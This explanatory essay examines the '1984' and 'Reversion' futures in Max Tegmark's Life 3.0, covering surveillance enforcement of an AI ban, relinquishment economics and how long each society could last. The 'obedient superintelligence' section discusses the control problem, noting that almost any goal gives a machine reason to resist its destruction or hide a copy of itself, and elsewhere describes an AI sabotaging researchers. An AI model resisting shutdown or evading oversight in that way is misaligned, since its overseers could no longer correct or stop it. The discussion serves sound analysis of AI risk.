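# The "1984" and "Reversion" scenarios in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

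## What are the two scenarios, and what were they written to do?

"1984" and "Reversion" are two of the twelve futures in Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about artificial intelligence (AI). In "1984", named after George Orwell's novel, a worldwide surveillance state run by people bans certain kinds of AI research. The ban holds for thousands of years, and nobody builds a machine far more intelligent than a human. In "Reversion", whoever controls the world returns humanity to the farming life of about 1,500 years ago. An engineered disease kills most people, and robots remove every trace of modern technology before disappearing themselves. The survivors have no means of building advanced AI and no memory of it.

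Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, Keating (2018), also a physicist, read *Life 3.0* as a cautionary tale, though a more hopeful one than the public warnings of Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk. In his reading, Tegmark demands that people prepare for superintelligent machines before they arrive, because this time they can't rely on learning from their mistakes. Keating also complained about how often Tegmark promotes the institute.

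Tegmark writes as a participant in the argument about advanced AI. He names three schools of thought that he thinks everyone should take seriously. Digital utopians welcome advanced AI, techno-sceptics think it is too far off to worry about, and the beneficial-AI movement, to which he belongs, thinks a good outcome is possible but takes hard work. On his diagram, he puts people who expect a bad outcome and oppose AI altogether outside the three and labels them "Luddites". "1984" and "Reversion" are the futures in which something like the Luddite view wins.

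### The purpose of chapter 5

Both scenarios come from the book's fifth chapter, "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years". Tegmark spends the previous chapter on how a race to build human-level AI might unfold, and in this one he turns to the millennia that follow. He isn't forecasting, and he writes that nobody knows how the race will go. Experts at the time disagreed widely about when human-level AI would arrive. In a poll at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, the median AI researcher expected it by 2055, but some guessed it would take hundreds of years or more.

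He wrote about the aftermath anyway because he thinks what people want will affect what they get. The Future of Life Institute's *superintelligence survey*, an online questionnaire that went with the book, rests on the same idea. People should work out what they want to happen and then try to bring it about, rather than passively ask "what will happen?" as if the future were fixed.

Tegmark opens the chapter by asking the reader seven questions. Should superintelligence exist? Should humans survive as they are, merge with machines, live on as software, or be replaced by something else? Should humans or machines be in control? Should AIs be conscious? Should a future civilisation maximise good experiences, minimise suffering, or not try to influence either? Should life spread into the cosmos? And should that civilisation strive for a purpose we can sympathise with, or is it enough that its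 members seem content?

Someone who cares mainly about the first three questions could find "1984" and "Reversion" quite attractive. Both worlds lack superintelligence, biological humans survive in both, and no machine rules them (though in "1984" no individual human has much control either). Both scenarios do worse on the later questions. Nobody in either world tries to make people happy or reduce suffering, the medieval-style farmers of "Reversion" will not settle other planets, and it is hard to name a purpose that either society serves beyond preserving itself as it is.

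### Superintelligence, AGI and relinquishment

Tegmark defines intelligence broadly, as the ability to accomplish complex goals. A chess program has narrow intelligence because it can accomplish only one goal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human, and superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. Neither definition includes consciousness or a robot body, which Tegmark thinks are distractions in discussions of danger because what a machine does is what matters to people.

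A 1965 argument by the British mathematician Irving Good connects AGI with superintelligence. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpasses people at every such task could design a better machine. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Tegmark calls this an intelligence explosion. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to stop the research early, because machines may go from manageable to unmanageable in little time. The state in "1984" stops before AGI by forbidding advanced AI research, and it watches its citizens with machine learning far below that level.

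*Relinquishment* means deliberately giving up a technology or research towards it. It is broad if it covers technological progress in general or whole fields, and narrow if it covers one dangerous line of development while the rest continues. "Reversion" is close to the most extreme form of broad relinquishment. "1984" is harder to classify. Its ban covers only certain kinds of AI research, which sounds narrow, but when Tegmark explains why the ban would require a worldwide totalitarian state, his claim is about broad relinquishment. It therefore matters whether his reasoning also applies to narrow relinquishment.

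### The Omegas and Prometheus

Tegmark takes the backstory of "Reversion" from the short piece of fiction that opens the book. In it, the Omegas, a secretive team inside a technology company, build an AI called Prometheus and make it extraordinarily good at one task, programming AI systems. They launch it at nine on a Friday morning, and by nightfall it has reached its tenth version. The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet and use it to make money, first from online piecework, then from animated films and many new technologies. They gain political influence through news channels. In time an alliance of their companies takes over most of what governments used to do, and a single power runs the planet. Tegmark ends the story there, without saying what the Omegas want to do with their power.

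The story's open ending lets Tegmark continue it in several ways. If the Omegas hand control to a Prometheus that wants human society to flourish, the result may be the "Benevolent Dictator" scenario, or "Protector God" if Prometheus then hides its existence. If they keep it locked up and working for them, the result is "Enslaved God". In a fourth continuation, "Reversion", robots under Prometheus's control clear away modern technology, and a thermonuclear explosion then destroys Prometheus and the last of the robots.

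"Reversion" is an odd member of the group of scenarios that avoid superintelligence, because it has one for a while. Somebody must first win the race to build a superintelligence, keep it obedient through the most violent operation in history, and then get rid of it. Those are the same dangers that make people want to avoid superintelligence. "1984" doesn't require building one first. It starts from the world of 2017 and surveillance technology that already existed.

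### Where the two stand among the twelve

Eight of the twelve scenarios, as Tegmark summarises them, include a superintelligence, whether as ruler, servant, neighbour or exterminator. At the end of the chapter he lists four ways to prevent superintelligence: an AI can prevent it ("Gatekeeper", which is also one of the eight), humans can prevent it ("1984"), people can deliberately forget the technology ("Reversion"), or nobody may have an incentive to build it ("Egalitarian Utopia").

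The last of these is the mildest and, by Tegmark's account, the shakiest. He takes "Egalitarian Utopia" from *Manna*, a 2003 novel by Marshall Brain, in which robots make everything people need, property no longer exists, and a guaranteed income leaves no reason to try to get rich. But Tegmark reports that this society invents more than ours, because people who no longer have to earn a living are free to follow their curiosity. Curiosity is enough to lead someone to build a superintelligence. He concedes that *Manna* never explains why one doesn't exist yet, and he suspects that continued progress would eventually produce one.

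Tegmark's fix is "Gatekeeper", an idea he credits to his colleague Anthony Aguirre. People build one superintelligence whose only job is to prevent a second, interfering as little as it can. It might begin by spreading the idea that humans should run their own affairs. If researchers kept trying to build one, it could distract them, then sabotage their work, and in the extreme case erase their memories of it. The drawback is that technological progress stops forever at whatever point the machine enforces. The plan also works only if its builders can give a superintelligence a goal that survives every round of self-improvement, and people who could reliably do that would have much less reason to fear superintelligence.

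In "1984", people rather than a machine prevent the development of superintelligence. Tegmark introduces the scenario, after nine others full of advanced technology, with a question many readers will already have: "Aren't things pretty nice the way they are right now, technology-wise?" He then describes what it would take to keep them that way. He presents "Reversion" as an escape from the totalitarianism of "1984", since nobody has to guard against superintelligence once the knowledge needed to build it is gone. Tegmark uses each scenario to address a complaint about an earlier one, but each also raises a new complaint.

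Superintelligence is also never built in "Self-Destruction", because humanity dies out first, perhaps through nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Tegmark classes it as an extinction scenario, which is reasonable because nobody in it is trying to prevent AI. But he also argues that people will need technology they don't yet have to survive asteroid impacts and, much later, a warming Sun. If so, societies that choose to stop advancing, as in "1984" and "Reversion", will eventually die out too.

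### Thought experiments without probabilities

Tegmark calls his list of scenarios incomplete, says he chose it to span the spectrum of possibilities, and admits that many of the entries give few details. He thinks every scenario contains something objectionable. When he asked friends and colleagues about them, he found no consensus, and people who liked a scenario usually disliked some part of it too.

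The sketches are thinnest on who makes the decisions. In "1984", "sufficiently powerful forces" choose to switch on the state, and Tegmark says nothing more about them. In "Reversion", he describes a propaganda campaign and a pandemic but doesn't say whether the Omegas or Prometheus ordered them. He also doesn't say what happens to the Omegas, who know a great deal about technology, in a pandemic designed to kill everyone with such knowledge.

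*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary on the institute's website, reduces each scenario to the same one or two sentences as the table near the start of Tegmark's chapter. It describes "Reversion" as a return to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish, the North American religious communities that refuse much modern technology, and omits the mass killing. Someone who has read only the summary and someone who has read the chapter could easily argue about "Reversion" while picturing different futures.

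Tegmark gives no odds for "1984" or "Reversion", but in the same chapter he does work out a probability for accidental nuclear war. He thinks the yearly chance of such a war is very unlikely to be as low as 1 in 1,000 if people carry on as they are. Even a yearly risk that small would make a war almost certain over the 10,000 years in the chapter's title, because the chance of avoiding one for that long is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005 per cent.

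The same arithmetic applies to a ban. A regime that prevents superintelligence would need a yearly risk of collapse of no more than about 1 in 14,400 to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years. Tegmark writes that the surveillance state lasts for many millennia, but he offers no estimate of this kind, and "Reversion" depends on a series of steps that must all succeed. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely, because it is another thing that has to go right.

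A sketch like this can make a vague wish, such as "Let's just not build it," more specific. Somebody who has read "1984" has to say who would enforce the decision, by what means, against whom and for how long, and may discover that they mind the enforcement more than they mind the AI. That is useful in a chapter meant to help readers find out what they want.

"1984" combines a ban on some AI research with total surveillance and the end of free thought, and "Reversion" combines a world without AI with the killing of most of its people. But a sketch can't show that these harms are necessary to prevent superintelligence, and rejecting either scenario doesn't imply rejecting a ban alone. None of the book's twelve scenarios has ordinary governments agree not to build superintelligence and use inspectors to check that everyone complies.

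## How would the 1984 state stop superintelligence, and is such a state necessary?

Tegmark starts "1984" from the wish to leave technology as it is, which has a long history. The Luddites resisted the machines of the Industrial Revolution and lost. The environmentalist Bill McKibben argued in *Enough* (2003) that people already have enough technology and should stop there. The "1984" state stops technological development permanently and everywhere.

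### How the state works

The state records every phone call, email, web search, page view and card payment on Earth. It follows people's movements through their phones and through cameras with face recognition. Tegmark thought in 2017 that the technology for this already existed, and that only political opposition had kept governments from using it in full. He quotes Wolfgang Schmidt, a former lieutenant colonel in the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, who said the American surveillance systems that Edward Snowden revealed would have been "a dream come true" for the Stasi. Schmidt could tap only forty phones at a time, so he had to drop one citizen from the list whenever he added another.

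Nobody could listen to all those recordings, so the state uses machine learning, far short of AGI, to pick out people who might be planning dissent. It then "neutralises" them before they become a threat. The engineer K. Eric Drexler foresaw this use of AI in *Engines of Creation* (1986), writing that with machines that understand speech, a state could listen to everyone "without employing half the population as listeners". But a state that depends on machine learning has to keep people who understand it, and they are the people best placed to break the ban, a problem Tegmark doesn't discuss.

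This state has no ruler. Power lies with the bureaucracy, and everyone in it follows harsh rules that no one can change or challenge. Citizens use the surveillance technology to keep one another in check, and Tegmark credits this arrangement with keeping the state going for many millennia. The state has also deleted the idea of superintelligence from the official historical records.

That deletion hides one of the scenario's drawbacks. People go without everything superintelligence could have given them, but most don't mind because they have never heard of it. Tegmark also counts stagnation and the silencing of anyone who objects to it as drawbacks. Freethinkers who want knowledge to grow and rules to change are occasionally born, but only those who tell nobody last long.

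### The argument from defection

Tegmark writes that a global totalitarian state is the only viable way to enforce broad relinquishment of technology, for reasons he calls simple economics. If some countries give up a transformative technology and others don't, those that keep it gradually become rich and powerful enough to take over.

Suppose a country that keeps the technology grows at 4 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows at 2 per cent. Its economy grows by just under 2 per cent a year relative to the rest of the world's (1.04/1.02), so its relative size doubles in about 36 years and increases about sevenfold in a century.

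That advantage is real but builds slowly. A defector that began with 1 per cent of world output would need about 237 years to match everyone else combined. The others would have plenty of time to notice and respond with sanctions or harsher measures. Tegmark's argument works only if they do nothing, or if the technology pays off much faster than ordinary growth. An intelligence explosion might pay off that fast, so the argument is stronger for AI than for most technologies.

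Tegmark's historical example is the First Opium War, which began in 1839. The Chinese had invented gunpowder but hadn't developed firearms as aggressively as the Europeans, and Britain defeated them. The war is a fair illustration of the danger of falling behind. But China had not joined an agreement to give up better guns, and nobody was inspecting British foundries. Britain also took only Hong Kong, an indemnity and trading rights, rather than taking over China.

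A ban can also require everyone to take part without requiring a totalitarian state. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections of chemical plants, without a world dictatorship forcing them to. Enforcement becomes totalitarian when it has to intrude on everyone's life, and whether it has to depends on how easily people can hide the forbidden activity.

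### What Kurzweil and Drexler wrote

Tegmark cites two authors as reaching the same conclusion. One is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who writes in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that broad relinquishment of technology would require a totalitarian system. But Kurzweil thinks even such a system would probably fail, because research would go underground, where it would favour destructive uses, and responsible scientists would lack the tools to develop defences.

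He also thinks such a system is unlikely to arise, because decentralised communication helps democracy. He cites the failed Soviet coup of 1991, when people used fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers to get round the state's control of information. Tegmark sees the same kind of technology as infrastructure for a dictatorship. Tegmark's view has held up better, since the phone that helps someone organise a protest also reveals their location.

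Kurzweil does support "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular dangerous capabilities while their field carries on. One example is a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He regards ordinary safety regulation as essentially the same thing. He also praises the biologists who paused gene-splicing research for ten months in the 1970s, until they agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference.

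But none of these examples involves AI. Kurzweil thinks an intelligent machine could get round barriers that would contain an unintelligent one, and that there can be no absolute protection against advanced AI. He believes that open, gradual development in a free market gives the best chance of machines that share human values. So he supports narrow relinquishment in general, but not as a way to prevent superintelligence.

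Drexler's remark about totalitarianism is narrower than Tegmark's because it concerns only assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. The people who built the first assemblers could slow others down by destroying the records of how they were made. But only "policing on a totalitarian scale" could stop others indefinitely, and Drexler thought such policing would be about as dangerous as what it was meant to prevent. He also doubted that anyone could stay perfectly vigilant forever.

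Drexler is writing about one technology, which makes it harder to confine the argument to broad relinquishment. The word "indefinitely" is important because he wanted activists to push for selective delay, so that defences would be ready before the dangers arrived.

Drexler also considered a verified worldwide ban on AI. He thought it more promising than local bans, which would only let a more repressive state take the lead, but he still expected it to fail. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, which gives inspectors something to look for, but AI develops out of ordinary computing in small, useful steps, with no obvious place to stop. Software is also intangible, and he asked how anyone could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" wasn't close to a breakthrough.

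### Banning one line of research

The "1984" state bans only certain kinds of AI research. Someone can support that ban and still want progress in medicine, energy and most uses of AI, and most countries could obey it without giving up economic growth. This removes much of the ordinary economic reason to defect, though the temptation to build the banned AI remains.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a well-known case for giving up particular technologies in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He was worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and wanted people to limit their pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the renunciation of biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally because they take enormous effort to create but are easy for others to copy, and an international convention followed in 1972.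 Joy thought verification would be difficult but possible. He wrote that it gets harder the more closely forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and he expected people to resist the loss of privacy it would involve.

That convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then broke it by running a huge secret weapons programme. But the programme didn't make the Soviet Union rich or help it take over the world, and the country collapsed in 1991.

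In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, gives more examples of technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including human cloning, genetic modification of humans, geoengineering and nuclear power. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people tend to assume.

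Her list is better evidence that superintelligence isn't inevitable than that a permanent ban would work. Many of the entries are delays, and few of the technologies would give a government nearly as much power over its rivals as advanced AI might. Still, countries with very different politics have restricted human genetic modification in similar ways, without a world government or an explicit agreement. Grace points out that people can also coordinate through stigma, shared information or similar local laws.

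Recent proposals for a halt try to answer Drexler by treating AI chips as the equivalent of the rare isotopes. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft international agreement based on controlling these chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track the chips and verify how their owners use them. People could still use existing AI.

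This would be intrusive for anyone who runs a data centre, but it wouldn't require a government to read everyone's email. Tegmark doesn't address this kind of arrangement in his argument.

### When defection doesn't pay

Tegmark's argument also assumes that a defector gains from the technology. Britain could control its guns, but a country that builds a superintelligence it can't control has no weapon it can use. Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the winner of the race may be the AI itself.

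A simple game in her 2022 essay shows why this matters. Two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. An ordinary arms race has only these payoffs. Grace adds a chance that building by either player destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10 units. The table gives one player's expected result for building, followed by the result for holding back.

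| Chance that building destroys everything | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 or 0 | −1 or −10 |
| 50% | −1 or 0 | −6 or −10 |
| 100% | −11 or 0 | −11 or −10 |

With Grace's payoffs, building is better whatever the other player does if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, and holding back is better whatever the other does if it is above 90 per cent. Between those thresholds, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back without anyone forcing them. Grace acknowledges that the numbers are made up, but the example shows that whether players race depends on what they believe about the danger as well as on the technology.

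The need for the players to believe in the danger is also the weak point, because they won't all believe in it equally. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent is still in an arms race, whatever everyone else thinks, so a ban has to hold against the most optimistic person who has the means to break it. The game also has only one step, while each of Drexler's small advances brings its own benefit. A country could cheat a little and profit from it for years before reaching a system it couldn't control.

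### Could a narrow ban turn into "1984"?

At first only governments and a few large companies would have the means to break a ban, but that might change. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would have to move from data centres to office buildings, and eventually to private basements.

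Downloadable models add to the problem, because nobody can recall the copies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If a government decided to stop at today's level, models close to that level would already be on private computers around the world. None of them is superintelligent, but people could use them to help with forbidden research.

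The draft agreement of 2025 tries to deal with this by also banning research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Its designers admit that advances in AI could still make it less effective. Unlike a limit on chips, a ban on research requires inspectors to know what people are working on, and perhaps what they are writing to one another, which is much closer to the world Tegmark describes. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same worry about global cooperation in general, listing efforts to reduce other worldwide risks among the possible new routes to totalitarian rule.

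But a halt would slow some of these trends. It would stop most of the research that produces better algorithms, and governments that control chip factories can limit chip production. So a narrow ban doesn't need a totalitarian state at the start, and it might last for decades without one. The case that it could last for thousands of years without one is much weaker. Tegmark's scenario makes the ban permanent, whereas the 2025 draft is meant to last until people can develop AI safely.

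### Would the state last?

Tegmark concedes that past totalitarian states generally proved unstable. The economist Bryan Caplan, previewing his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" on the blog Econlib in 2005, called this the best thing one can say about them. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to move towards a market economy after Mao's death. Caplan asked whether these regimes had to be short-lived or merely happened to be.

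Caplan thought several changes could make a future totalitarian regime more durable. 80,000 Hours, which researches global problems and careers, highlights three of them in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*: the absence of rival states, better surveillance and longer-lived leaders. Tegmark's state has the first two, and it doesn't need the third because it has no leader to replace. On Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower.

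The Soviet Union lasted 69 years. A regime with a 1 in 70 risk of collapse each year would have less than one chance in a million of lasting 1,000 years. The title of Tegmark's chapter refers to the next 10,000 years. To have even odds of lasting that long, the "1984" state would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,400, which is about 200 times lower than 1 in 70.

Calculations like this can mislead because they assume that the risk is known and constant. Suppose there is one chance in ten that modern surveillance makes a world state practically permanent. Then the chance of its lasting 10,000 years is about 10 per cent, however fragile it would be otherwise. Caplan's 5 per cent makes more sense on this reasoning, since he must be assuming that a future regime could be much more durable than the Soviet Union.

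According to *Stable totalitarianism*, past regimes fell to outside forces, resistance at home or a gradual change in values. A world state has no outside enemies, and total surveillance might deal with resistance. A change in values is harder to rule out over 400 generations, even if the rules are supposed to be unchangeable. Unchangeable rules are also dangerous, because no one can adapt them to a plague, a changing climate or a surveillance failure. Even if the state survived, the ban could fail, since one successful secret project would be enough.

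In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that some future invention may make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless governments become much better at policing and at acting together. The more probable that is, he argues, the stronger the case for comprehensive surveillance and global governance. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that different dangers have different remedies, and that one technology can reduce the risk from another. A commenter on the essay points out that Bostrom also discusses the dangers of surveillance and global governance.

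Even if Bostrom's reason is sound, the officials of "1984" couldn't use it if the deletion had worked, because they wouldn't know what superintelligence is. They would have to enforce a burdensome ban for thousands of years without knowing its purpose, and recognise any new route to a machine they had never heard of.

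## What happens in Reversion, and how long could it last?

Nobody has to enforce a ban in "Reversion", because no one is left who could break it. The story picks up after the Omegas have taken over the world.

A global propaganda campaign romanticises the simple farming life of 1,500 years ago. An engineered pandemic, officially blamed on terrorists, then cuts the world's population to about 100 million. Its makers secretly target it so that nobody who knows anything about science or technology survives. Robots controlled by Prometheus empty and flatten the cities, on the pretext that crowds spread infection. The survivors receive large tracts of land and learn to farm, fish and hunt with early medieval tools.

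Meanwhile, armies of robots remove the factories, power lines and paved roads. They also stop anyone who tries to record how modern technology worked or to rebuild it. Once everybody has forgotten the technology, the robots dismantle one another, and a thermonuclear explosion vaporises the last few along with Prometheus.

Of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, about 7.4 billion would die and 1.3 per cent would survive. The real world of 1,500 years ago probably had around 200 million people, so the recreated one has about half as many.

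If the disease literally killed everyone with any knowledge of science, it would kill almost everyone who had been to school. The survivors would mostly be small children and very poor adults, and even they would remember phones and aeroplanes. The robots would have to stay until the last of these people had died and their grandchildren no longer took the stories seriously. That might take a century, though Tegmark gives no figure. Until the robots leave, the survivors live under a machine that controls what they may write and build, even though Tegmark credits "Reversion" with freeing people from totalitarianism.

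### The Amish comparison

The phrase "in the style of the Amish", from the one-line summary that Conn reproduces, is misleading about both the Amish and the scenario.

The Amish ban few technologies outright. The historian Steven Nolt (2015), in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, describes an Amish man who rejects cell phones but holds patents and runs a workshop full of advanced machining equipment. Each church district, of roughly sixteen to twenty households, reviews its rules twice a year, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. Their main concern is whether a device would make people too independent of one another, so they often distinguish between using something and owning it. For example, someone forbidden to own a car can hire a non-Amish driver. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, Amish households installed telephones in the early 1900s, then disconnected them in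 1910 after gossip over the lines caused quarrels. Later they put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes.

In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, the media scholar Lindsay Ems calls the Amish "technology-agnostic". One of her examples is the black-box phone, which connects a landline handset to the mobile network for building crews who work away from home. It has no texting or internet, and its designers deliberately made it awkward to carry. A writer for the University of Chicago Divinity School visited Holmes County, Ohio, in 2021 and saw dozens of Amish people riding electric bicycles.

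The Amish also live inside a modern state. They sell to non-Amish customers, and the United States exempts them from military conscription and from schooling up to the age of sixteen, as EBSCO's *Amish Culture* notes. So they can limit their technology without worrying about a better-armed neighbour, and their example can't show that a whole world could live that way. Unlike the survivors in "Reversion", who have no vote and nowhere else to go, Amish members accept the rules when they are baptised and can leave, though Ems warns that shunning can be devastating.

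### An obedient superintelligence

The plan depends on solving the control problem, which is how to get a machine far more intelligent than its makers to do what they intend. Prometheus must stay obedient, perhaps for decades after the people who gave the orders have died, and then let itself be destroyed.

That last step is especially demanding. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid destruction, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Even a machine whose only goal was to keep the world free of advanced technology would have a reason to stay, since people might reinvent that technology. The Omegas would need Prometheus to care about the plan enough to carry it out, but not enough to guard the result. They would also need to know that it hadn't hidden a copy of itself, and nobody left on Earth could check.

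People with that much control over a superintelligence would have gentler choices. The "Gatekeeper" scenario uses similar control to prevent a second superintelligence without killing anyone. The best reason to destroy Prometheus is that it might be inherited by a tyrant, whom it would obey, but that justifies destroying only one machine. The Omegas could order Prometheus to destroy the AI laboratories and chip factories and then itself, leaving farms and hospitals alone. People would probably rebuild the laboratories within decades, so the mass killing would delay the next superintelligence for longer.

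### What Tegmark objects to

Tegmark says Reversion gives people "over a millennium" without worries about AI or totalitarianism. His explicit objections concern what happens after that. He thinks people will eventually either return to high technology or die out. A large asteroid could kill them, and in about a billion years the warming Sun will boil away the oceans. He also considers it naive to expect people like us to exist 100 million years from now, since our species has existed for less than 1 per cent of that time.

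Tegmark doesn't object to the killing, though he may think it needs no comment. Still, if duration were the only problem, a longer "Reversion" would be better, and he suggests a way to lengthen it. In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, a plan shortens a dark age from 30,000 years to 1,000. Tegmark points out that clever planners could instead prolong one, for example by erasing all knowledge of agriculture. He doesn't mention that hunting and gathering probably fed only a few million people before farming began, so most of the 100 million survivors would have to die too.

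The harm would also continue long after the pandemic. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022), Luisa Rodriguez attributes much of the rise in life expectancy, from about 35 in 1800 to over 70 now, to simple measures such as toilets, handwashing and a drink of sugar, salt and clean water for people with diarrhoea. Medieval villagers could manage most of these if they knew about germs, but in "Reversion" nobody does. If the population stayed at 100 million and people lived for 35 years on average, nearly 3 billion people would live and die in the first thousand years, with about half today's lifespan.

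### Would people rediscover modern technology?

Tegmark's evidence for a long gap is that Europeans largely forgot some Roman technologies for about a thousand years, until the Renaissance. Rodriguez writes that people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon and the Colosseum were still standing. So people might not learn much from a ruin that the robots overlooked. She also describes islanders in Vanuatu who forgot how to make seaworthy canoes and were stuck on their island for generations.

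But the Roman example concerns particular skills in one part of the world. While western Europe lacked concrete, China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, the magnetic compass and water-powered textile machinery. The economic historian Eric Jones, whom Rodriguez cites, sees this as the beginning of an industrial revolution that later stalled. If he is right, people starting from early medieval technology could come close to industrializing in about 600 years, well under Tegmark's millennium. In actual history, Britain's Industrial Revolution began about 1,250 years after the year 500, and today's AI followed roughly 250 years later.

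Rodriguez estimated how long recovery might take after a catastrophe. Farming began roughly 10,000 years before industry, so she treated the arrival of industry as a random event with an average wait of 10,000 years. This gave a 90 per cent range of 500 to 30,000 years. If Britain's Industrial Revolution was a lucky accident, the average wait could be about 90,000 years. Survivors would have books, tools and scrap metal, and would probably keep some useful institutions and values, so she shortened these estimates to between 100 and 3,700 years in the better case and between 1,000 and 33,000 in the worse one.

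"Reversion" removes the books and machines, so her longer estimates fit it better. If the average wait is 10,000 years, the chance of going 1,000 years without an industrial revolution is about 90 per cent (e^−0.1), and the chance of going 10,000 years is about 37 per cent (e^−1). These figures probably make "Reversion" look too durable, because in a model like this a society with iron ploughs and watermills is no closer to industry than the first farmers were.

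The condition of the planet would matter too. Miners have already taken most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur and much of the easiest fossil fuel. After an ordinary collapse, people could make up for some of this by scavenging, but in "Reversion" the robots have cleared away the remains. Coal would be less of a problem. Rodriguez points out that one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Farmers might even do better than their medieval predecessors, because Tegmark doesn't say that the robots take away modern seeds.

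Erasing agriculture might not make Reversion last much longer. People in several separate regions began farming within about 5,000 years of one another, after the climate became stable at the end of the last glacial period. Rodriguez therefore expects people who lost farming to recover it quickly as long as the climate stays suitable.

The propaganda might persuade survivors to reject technology for a while, but Rodriguez doubts that every group everywhere would keep rejecting it for centuries when better tools bring immediate benefits. Forcing them to do so would take the kind of weapons and surveillance that the robots have just removed. The incentive to defect that Tegmark describes in "1984" returns as soon as one village has a better plough or gun, and Reversion has no world state to stop defectors.

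Rodriguez posted her work as a rough, outdated draft and warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. She had come to think that long stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, writes in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) that Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord think survivors of a collapse would very probably recover fully in most cases. Baum's own earlier work with colleagues was less optimistic. For "Reversion", a gap of several hundred to several thousand years seems plausible. Tegmark's "over a millennium" is a reasonable guess within that range, but the Omegas couldn't count on the gap lasting that long.

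### Would nature kill them first?

Natural extinction is a much slower threat. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) worked out how high the yearly risk could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). People would have had only about one chance in a million of lasting this long if the risk were 1 in 14,000, and about one chance in ten if it were 1 in 87,000. The true risk is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000.

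Ord's own estimate is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million per year, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe* (2020). It also covers a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

| Yearly risk | Risk over 1,000 years | Risk over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 (almost certain upper limit) | 6.9% | 51% |
| 1 in 87,000 (likely upper limit) | 1.1% | 10.9% |
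| 1 in 870,000 (likely upper limit, whole genus) | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (Ord's estimate) | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The first three rows are upper limits, so the real risk could be far lower. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit Earth about once every 6 million years, so the chance of an impact in any 10,000-year period is about 1 in 600. Very large volcanic eruptions are more common, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but most of them probably wouldn't threaten the whole species. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

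Baum objects that we can learn little about modern civilisation from this long record, because modern civilisation depends on infrastructure that earlier people didn't have. His objection is much weaker for "Reversion", because villagers with ploughs are far more like the people who set the record than we are. A solar storm that would wreck our power grids would do them little harm. They would also be more numerous and more widely spread than Stone Age people were, which should help them survive. As *Extinction of the human species* notes, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across a wide range of environments to cause extinction.

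In other ways they might be worse off. Farmers who rely on a few crops could starve in a volcanic winter that hunter-gatherers with a more varied diet might survive. People in Reversion couldn't track or deflect an asteroid, whereas NASA changed the orbit of a small one in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. The record also covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined, so it can't rule out a high risk from the warming left behind by industry, or from an engineered disease that keeps circulating after killing nearly everyone.

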